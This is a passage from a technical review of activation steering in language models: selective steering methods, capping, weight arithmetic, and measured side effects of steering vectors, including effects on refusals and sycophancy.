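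These results come from steering with the weights of a linear classifier, but they are still relevant to contrast vectors. In this model, the classifier direction was close to the difference of means, with a cosine that averaged 0.94 over the layers for honesty and 0.99 for compassion.

They compared three methods:

- *Uniform addition* adds the same vector to every token's activation.
- *Steer-to-target* changes only activations whose projection is below a threshold, and moves all of them to the same high projection.
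- *Steer-to-mirror* also changes only activations below the threshold, but moves each one in proportion to its distance from the threshold. At a strength of 1, it reflects the projection to the other side.

This example uses a threshold of 4 and a target of 10. The last column shows capping, a related method that raises low projections only to the threshold.

| Original projection | Add 6 | Steer to target | Steer to mirror | Cap |
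|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 13 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3.9 | 9.9 | 10 | 4.1 | 4 |
| −2 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

Steer-to-target leaves an activation at 4.1 alone but moves one at 3.9 to 10. If many ordinary tokens lie just below the threshold, steer-to-target changes them drastically even though they needed little or no correction, while steer-to-mirror hardly changes them.

Herbster and colleagues explain their MMLU results this way. Ordinary questions contain neither lies nor honest confessions, but in Llama-3.3-70B their tokens fell around or below the honesty threshold. The table gives honesty and compassion scores from 0 to 100 under the harmful system prompts, and MMLU accuracy for the same vector and strength.

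| Method | Honesty | MMLU with honesty vector | Compassion | MMLU with compassion vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Uniform addition | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Steer-to-target | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Steer-to-mirror | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

Steer-to-target lowered accuracy by about 16 points with the honesty vector but only 4 with the compassion vector. Steer-to-mirror preserved the most accuracy with both vectors but restored the least honesty and compassion. The table therefore doesn't compare the methods at equal effect, and part of steer-to-mirror's advantage may come from weaker steering.

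A test on Qwen3.6-27B supports the explanation about ordinary tokens. With the honesty vector, steer-to-target changed MMLU accuracy by no more than about 0.6 points, even at the same nominal strength. That strength set the target 36 standard deviations beyond the average for honest responses, so steering could greatly shift an ordinary token on the wrong side of the threshold.

Steering away from toxicity gives a fairer comparison, because the three methods had similar effects on Llama-3.3-70B. Uniform addition raised the non-toxicity score from 20 to 85, steer-to-target raised it to 83, and steer-to-mirror raised it to 79. Herbster and colleagues then ran AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares steered and unsteered responses to ordinary instructions. Steer-to-target won between 44% and 51% of the comparisons over its whole range of strengths, and steer-to-mirror won between 49% and 53%.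 Uniform addition won 37% at a strength of 1 and only 6% at a strength of 3, which was the strength that produced its non-toxicity score of 85.

At that strength, the judge rated the coherence of outputs under uniform addition at 90.5 out of 100, only 3 points below the model with a harmless prompt and no steering. A model can therefore become much less useful while its judged coherence stays high. The comparison isn't exact because the experimenters measured coherence at layer 26 and win rates at layer 29.

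Responses also became more repetitive over long conversations. When the compassion vector was added uniformly, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a single response rose from about 4% to 18% over ten turns, while it stayed stable with steer-to-mirror. At high strengths, uniform addition also lengthened single replies to distressed users from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

A loss of ability can look like successful steering. Herbster and colleagues had models play Among Us, a game in which two impostors lie to the rest of the crew. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with steer-to-target and to 80% with steer-to-mirror. They attribute the change to honesty, arguing that neither method measurably harmed the model's abilities. But steer-to-target with the same vector had lowered this model's MMLU score by 16 points, so the impostors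 may have lost some games because they played badly.

### Which cause explains the losses?

Steering with a contrast vector can lower a model's scores because the vector contains a confound, is applied too strongly, or changes activations that needed no change. These causes can act together, but each should produce a different pattern of scores.

For moderate strengths, the change in a score is roughly

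change = aα − bα²

where α is the steering strength. The term aα depends on the vector's direction and changes sign when the experimenter reverses the vector. If the vector happens to contain "careless answers", for instance, adding it should lower the score and subtracting it should raise the score. The term bα² is the same for both signs, so a positive b means that a push either way does harm.

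Testing a vector with both signs separates the part of the loss that depends on the sign from the part that doesn't. In Li and colleagues' results for Llama 2, the part that didn't depend on the sign was 4.3 points for immediate rewards, 7.4 for opposing LGBTQ rights and 6.3 for self-awareness. The part that did was only 0.7, 0.1 and 2.2 points, respectively. This suggests that the size of the push mattered more than a confound that makes answers better or worse.

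However, some confounds do harm whether the vector is added or subtracted. If a vector contains the difference between the answer letters A and B, adding it favours one letter and subtracting it favours the other, and either bias lowers accuracy on a multiple-choice test. The clearest way to test for a confound is to filter it out and compare the filtered and unfiltered vectors at strengths that affect the concept equally. In an experiment with a planted topic, Xenos and colleagues showed that filtering can improve steering, but they scored relevance and fluency, not performance on unrelated tasks.

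There is better evidence that steering strength matters. Raj found a rank correlation of 0.82 between strength, relative to the usual length of an activation, and the increase in prediction error on Wikipedia text. Under the formula, a small reduction in strength can help a lot, because when the squared term dominates, halving the strength halves the effect on the concept but cuts the loss to a quarter.

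The rescaling before each layer's computation is one way a strong push can do harm. If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation, rescaling shrinks the original content as follows:

| Length of the added vector, relative to the activation | Original content left after rescaling |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 45% |

Uniform addition and the selective methods had similar effects on toxicity but very different win rates, so steering strength can't explain all of the capability loss. The main difference between them is that the selective methods leave many activations unchanged. This comparison is the best evidence that unnecessary changes to activations cause some of the loss.

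### Steering only when needed

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS, 2025) separates the decision about when to steer from the method of steering. It computes a strength for each input and layer, and steers strongly only where it detects the unwanted behaviour. Adding it to an existing steering method is a fairly direct test of whether unnecessary changes cause harm. The paper reports that doing so improved the trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving usefulness. DSAS depends on good detection, though, and the honesty threshold in Llama-3.3-70B is an example of a detector mistaking ordinary text for a problem.

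Capping avoids large jumps even when detection is imperfect. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used it in *The Assistant Axis*, a study of how chat models drift away from their usual character. They had models play many different roles, then subtracted the average activation for those roles from the average for the default assistant. The result is a contrast vector pointing towards the assistant. They then changed the activations according to

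h' = h + max(0, τ − h·u)u

where u is the direction scaled to length 1 and τ is a threshold based on the projections that the model normally produces. If the projection is already above τ, nothing changes. If it is below, capping raises it exactly to τ. The name comes from treating drift away from the assistant as the quantity with an upper limit.

Lu and colleagues report that capping substantially reduced harmful responses to jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona, with little or no loss on capability benchmarks. Capping limits both how many activations change and how much each one changes, so the result doesn't show which limit matters more. Capping also can't strengthen a trait beyond the threshold, so it is better suited to keeping a model within its normal range than to adding a new style.

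### Preserving the length of the activation

Norm-preserving methods rotate an activation towards the concept direction instead of adding to it, so its length stays the same. The rule for a rotation by an angle θ is

h' = cos θ · h + sin θ · ‖h‖w

where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and w is the part of the concept direction perpendicular to h, scaled to length 1.

Rotating the activation instead of adding a vector to it does not remove the problem in the table above. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length turns the activation by 45 degrees. After the next layer rescales its input, 71% of the original content is left, the same as after a 45-degree rotation. But addition also makes the activation in the residual stream longer, so later layers' outputs make up a smaller share of the total. Rotation avoids this, and it can't overshoot the concept direction if the experimenter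 limits the angle.

Yang and colleagues tested a rotation method, Spherical Steering, and it didn't beat prompting either, so preserving the activation's length isn't enough by itself to remove steering's disadvantage. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) combines rotation with a rule for choosing layers. Measuring the rotation's contribution would require comparing it with addition at the same layers and with the same effect on the concept.

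### Subtracting one model from another

Experimenters can also apply contrast subtraction to a model's weights. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025), Fierro and Roger fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite. They then subtract the weights of the second copy from those of the first and add the difference to the original model:

θ' = θ + α(θ₊ − θ₋)

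Here θ is the original weights, and θ₊ and θ₋ are the weights of the two fine-tuned copies. Subtracting one copy's weights from the other's cancels the original weights and any changes the copies share. If both learned to write shorter answers, for example, the subtraction should remove most of that change. As with activations, any difference between the two training sets besides the behaviour can remain.

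The effect on a running model is different from adding a fixed vector. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the edited layer computes

W'x = Wx + α(W₊ − W₋)x

The second term is the change, and it depends on x, so the edit can have a large effect on some inputs and almost none on others without a separate detector. Adding a steering vector applies the same change to every input.

Fierro and Roger found that weight steering often controlled behaviour better than activation steering on unfamiliar kinds of input before the model's general abilities declined. This fits the idea that adding a fixed vector does harm by changing activations on inputs that need no change. But their method also trains on the desired output and edits many layers, and either could explain the advantage. It requires two rounds of fine-tuning, whereas a difference of means requires only recorded activations.

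## Which other behaviours change, and can the changes be predicted?

Steering can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways without changing its scores on maths and general knowledge. The model might hedge more, ask fewer questions or sound less expert. An experimenter who checks a few behaviours by hand has to guess in advance which ones will change.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) listed 67 behaviours of chat assistants, such as empathy, giving examples, asking for clarification and strictness in refusing. They steered each behaviour in turn and scored the other 66 as well. The results form a *cross-effect matrix*, a table with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

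### Building the matrix

They built one matrix each for Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B:

1. For each behaviour, they wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and one suppressing it. They took the difference of means at the last prompt token of a middle layer.
2. They added the vector at every token, at five strengths running from negative to positive. The range stopped before the text degenerated, which they defined as a rise of more than 20% in perplexity or heavy repetition.
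3. At each strength, the model answered 96 prompts four times. The prompts came from six sets, including coding problems, messages from upset users and borderline-harmful requests, because a behaviour can change only where it has an occasion to appear.
4. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every response for all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.
5. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased, then averaged the slopes over the prompts.

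The average slope is the matrix entry M_ij, where i is the steered behaviour and j the measured one. Multiplying it by w_i, the width of the range of strengths for vector i, gives a change in score:

Δ_ij = w_i M_ij

This is the change from the strongest steering against behaviour i to the strongest steering towards it, so steering in only one direction from the unsteered model would produce about half that change.

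Some vectors did not reliably change their target behaviour. The experimenters dropped these vectors' rows from the matrices, leaving 52, 52 and 47 steered behaviours in the three models, but kept all 67 columns. Each matrix required about 128,000 responses.

### How common are side effects?

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect after correction for thousands of comparisons. On average, steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, but this control covered just six cases.

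These are some of the largest effects in Gemma-3-4B:

| Steered behaviour | Measured behaviour | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Initiative | +1.09 |
| Working towards a resolution | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Giving minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Making code more secure | Initiative | +0.92 |
| Using analogies | Simplicity for novices | +0.89 |
| Explaining policies clearly | Punchy advertising copy | −0.89 |

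Here, initiative means volunteering suggestions the user didn't ask for. Most of these effects fit a single pattern, in which the model elaborates more or becomes terser. This pattern explains about 64% of the variance in these matrices. A single pattern would explain all of it if every row of a matrix were a multiple of the same list of changes.

Steering's estimated effect on scores through response length explains only 11% to 19% of the variance. Removing the usual effect of length from the judge's scores also left the pattern in place. The judge doesn't simply give all these behaviours similar scores either, because the strongest shared pattern in unsteered responses explains only 9% to 10% of the variance.

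Many side effects have little to do with elaboration. For 43% to 50% of the significant effects, most of the change remains after subtracting the pattern. In the two Gemma models, these include most of the effects on safety behaviours.

The scores are less certain than one might expect from the number of responses. A judge from another model family ranked responses in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. To check the scores against human judgement, one of the experimenters rated 20 responses for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, starting from ratings drafted by a language model. These ratings met the experimenters' preset standard for agreement with the judge, a rank correlation of 0.70, for only four behaviours. The matrix therefore shows changes in behaviour as judged by language models, and people might disagree about some of the columns.

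### Effects that change sign when reversed

Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among the pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. Nearly all of these reversals held up when the experimenters split the prompts at random and compared the halves.

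An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose activations have two coordinates, detail and caveats. Thorough texts contain more of both, so the thoroughness vector is (2, 1). Texts that disclose uncertainty contain more caveats but less detail, so the uncertainty vector is (−1, 2). The judge scores thoroughness by detail alone and uncertainty by caveats alone.

| Vector added | Change in thoroughness | Change in uncertainty disclosed |
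|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness, (2, 1) | +2 | +1 |
| Uncertainty, (−1, 2) | −1 | +2 |

Vectors A and B affect each other, but one effect is positive and the other negative. The cosine between them is 0, which suggests that neither should affect the other. No other cosine value could predict both effects, because the cosine of A with B equals the cosine of B with A and so gives the same prediction for both.

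In the real matrices, the cosine between steering vectors explained 1% to 19% of the variance for behaviours left out of the fit. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%, but Ong and colleagues chose that version for each model after seeing the results.

Asymmetry can't account for all of this failure. A symmetric prediction must be wrong about one of the two effects in each reversed pair, but it could still get the sign right for 87% to 91% of the individual effects across all the pairs compared. More basically, the cosine compares how two sets of texts differ from their negative sets, while a side effect depends on how later layers respond to the added vector. The cosine also doesn't account for how easily some behaviours change under almost any steering. The measured behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in the size of the effects, while the steered behaviour alone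 explained only 5% to 15%.

The cosine between two vectors also depends on the layer. *ORBIT* (2026), a paper on steering several attributes at once, reports that the same two vectors can be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another. Even when a cosine correctly predicts whether another behaviour will increase or decrease, it can predict the size of the change poorly. In *PERSONA* (2026), vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a correlation of 0.60. Steering towards nervousness made the model more careless, but the increase in carelessness was only 18% of the increase in nervousness.

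### Does overlap with the refusal direction predict safety?

Steering a model toward harmless traits can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. Researchers disagree about whether the steering vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicts this effect.

Li and colleagues found that it explained at least 85% of the variance in vectors' effects on safety in five of six models, but almost none in the smallest. In contrast, Ong and colleagues found weak negative correlations, from −0.22 to −0.11, between a vector's cosine with their refusal direction and its effect on refusals. Their 95% intervals exclude correlations above 0.19, and a useful check would need a clearly positive one.

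The studies differ in ways that could explain this. Li and colleagues chose their refusal direction for its ability to control refusals, so the model's later layers are known to respond to it, whereas Ong and colleagues compared vectors with an ordinary difference of means. Ong and colleagues also tested about 50 vectors per model, while the statistics Li and colleagues report imply only about nine. A high cosine may therefore be informative if the refusal direction is well tested, but a low cosine with an untested direction is not evidence that steering is safe.

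### Forecasting without steering

Ong and colleagues developed a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently. It uses a steering vector for the behaviour that the experimenter changes and a probe, here a linear predictor of the judge's score, for the behaviour that might change as a result. It works as follows:

1. Collect between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered responses, with the judge's scores. Record the activations at the steering layer and at a later layer, four or five layers on.
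2. For each behaviour j, train a probe r_j that predicts the score from the later activation.
3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
4. Multiply the steering vector v_i by W to estimate how it will have changed by the later layer, then take the dot product with the probe:

predicted effect of i on j = (Wv_i)·r_j

Swapping i and j gives (Wv_j)·r_i, which can have the opposite sign. In the invented example, suppose W changes nothing and the probes match the judge, so they are (1, 0) for thoroughness and (0, 1) for uncertainty. The forecast is then +1 for the effect of thoroughness on uncertainty and −1 for the reverse, as in the table.

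To test it, the experimenters hid the results for one steered behaviour at a time and predicted the side effects of steering it. The scores below are rank correlations between the predicted and measured effects. A score of 1 means the predictions put the behaviours in exactly the right order, from most suppressed to most amplified.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
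| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe, without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Full forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Estimated limit from measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast predicts better than the cosine but remains far below the limit. Copying from a similar vector works better than the forecast, but requires a matrix that someone has already measured. The table covers only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. Over all 67, the forecast's correlations fall to between 0.22 and 0.30.

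Most of the error seems to come from the probes. When the experimenters steered the model and gave the probes the actual change in activation, the correlations were only 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34. The probes were trained on ordinary text, so they may be less accurate on activations that steering has pushed outside the usual range.

The forecast is more useful for predicting the direction of a change than its size. Ranking behaviours by their average change under other steering vectors identifies the largest side effects more accurately than the forecast does, but it requires a matrix of measured changes. Among the 10% of effects forecast to be largest, the predicted direction was correct in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

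However, the cosine did almost as well on this test. It was right for 66% to 75% of its own top tenth, and the difference from the forecast was too small to distinguish from chance. The forecast is more clearly better at ordering the whole list of side effects, and it also covers behaviours with no working steering vector.

The forecast also misses most of the largest effects. Only 18% to 23% of the effects in the actual top tenth were also in the forecast's top tenth, though it got the direction right for at least 90% of those. Someone deciding which behaviours to test before using a vector would do better to start with the ones that change under most kinds of steering, if a matrix for the model exists, and use the forecast to predict the direction of each change.

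### Side effects in other tests

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models to change refusals, reduce hallucination or reduce social bias, using five methods, and checked each intervention on 18 datasets. The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to prolong a conversation, and in moral and political judgements. These changes averaged more than 10 points in Llama-3.1-8B and about 5 in the other two models. Reasoning scores moved by less than 2 points on average, although most of the reasoning tests were multiple-choice.

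The same intervention could have opposite side effects in different models. Steering against hallucinations that contradict a supplied text moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. Across models, the shifts from hallucination steering ranged from 28 points left to 25 points right. Side effects measured in one model are therefore a poor guide to those in another.

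These results exclude the most disruptive settings, because the experimenters discarded any that greatly changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions. Without that filter, steering often changed refusals and hallucination more effectively, but its side effects often more than doubled. Steering only when a prompt resembled the target cases reduced the side effects, except for social bias, where ordinary prompts looked too similar to the target ones.

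### Impure vectors or linked behaviours?

In the invented example, the uncertainty vector lowers thoroughness because the uncertain texts happened to contain less detail. Filtering out that confound would leave (0, 2), which adds caveats and doesn't affect detail. But if caveats cause the model's later layers to produce less text, even the clean vector makes the model less thorough, and better examples won't help. The matrix entry is negative in both cases, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

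Siu and colleagues suggest another possibility, *superposition*. A model may represent more features than it has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. Even a perfectly matched set of examples would then produce a vector that changes unrelated features. They did not test this hypothesis.

Some links between behaviours follow from how the behaviours are defined. For example, the judge is instructed to score a response higher on minimal answers if it leaves out anything the user didn't request, and higher on initiative if it adds it, so no vector can raise both scores. Ong and colleagues checked whether such mutually exclusive pairs dominated the matrix, and found that they made up about the same share of the significant effects as of all pairs, between 12% and 18%.

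One way to tell whether a side effect comes from an impure vector or from a link between behaviours in the model is to produce the behaviour without a vector. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, asked three models to adopt one of twelve styles. A judge compared each response with one the same model gave without the style instruction. Responses seemed more expert in only 25.6% of comparisons when the model was asked to be concise, where 50% would mean no effect. Asking for expertise made responses seem more efficient (66.0%), but asking for efficiency made them seem less expert (34.6%).

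No steering vector was involved, so an impure vector can't explain these effects. But a prompt can also introduce unintended concepts. The word "concise" may suggest casual conversation as well as brevity. The judge may also rate responses as more expert just because they are longer.

Asking for both behaviours at once shows whether the model can combine them. Cho and colleagues tried this with prompts, and also by adding a contrast vector for the style that the first prompt had suppressed. These are the win rates for Llama-3-8B against its unstyled responses:

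| Intervention | Concise | Expert | Curious | Empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the first style in the pair only | 81% | 28% | 82% | 44% |
| Ask for both styles | 48% | 71% | 93% | 88% |
| Ask for the first, add a vector for the second | 37% | 66% | 94% | 82% |

The first two columns cover one pair of behaviours, and the last two cover another. Concision and expertise traded off under both methods, which suggests a real conflict, at least as this judge applies the terms. The model became less empathetic when asked only to be curious, but it could easily be both curious and empathetic. So a link between two behaviours can be a default that another instruction or vector overrides.

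If impurity causes a side effect, removing the overlap between vectors should reduce that side effect. Li and colleagues removed the component along the refusal direction from their steering vectors, and this consistently reduced the vectors' effect on safety. This result supports impurity as the cause, provided the filtered vectors still produce their intended traits as strongly as before.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried to make a model less sycophantic without making it less warm. Their method gives each trait its own coordinate, even if the original vectors overlap, and sets both coordinates to chosen levels together. The scores are percentages:

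| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Against sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Towards warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by adding the vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, with separate coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Using separate coordinates recovered some warmth, but the model was still much less warm than before steering. Ogasawara and colleagues suspect the contrast examples are the cause, since some texts written to show one trait also showed the other, and hardly any were warm without being sycophantic. If they are right, examples of warm disagreement should produce a better vector. They also cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them more sycophantic. That link doesn't depend on a steering vector, but training examples can mix the two traits just as contrast examples can.

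*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that forcing vectors for the Big Five personality traits to be perpendicular reduced their overlap but also made steering substantially weaker. Any reduction in side effects may therefore only reflect the weaker steering. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, likewise conclude that overlap between these traits limits how independently anyone can control them.

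A stronger test would use several vectors for the same behaviour, each built from independently written examples, and compare their side effects at strengths that produce the behaviour to the same degree. Side effects that vary between vectors probably come from the examples or the method. For example, Siu and colleagues found that two methods for reducing unsupported claims in Llama-3.1-8B had opposite effects on how often the model contradicted a supplied text, although the methods also added their vectors at different tokens.

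Side effects that every vector shares are more likely to come from the model, especially if prompting and fine-tuning also produce them. Handa, Wu and colleagues compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning for the Big Five traits in *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models*, a design suited to this question.

These tests would suit the elaboration pattern, which is strong under steering but weak in ordinary responses. That difference suggests that many of the vectors share a component that lengthens explanations, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because other variation in ordinary responses could hide the pattern there. Ong and colleagues removed length from the judge's scores but did not change the vectors. Filtering elaboration out of the vectors and measuring the matrix again would show how many of the side effects came from the contrasts used to build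 the vectors.
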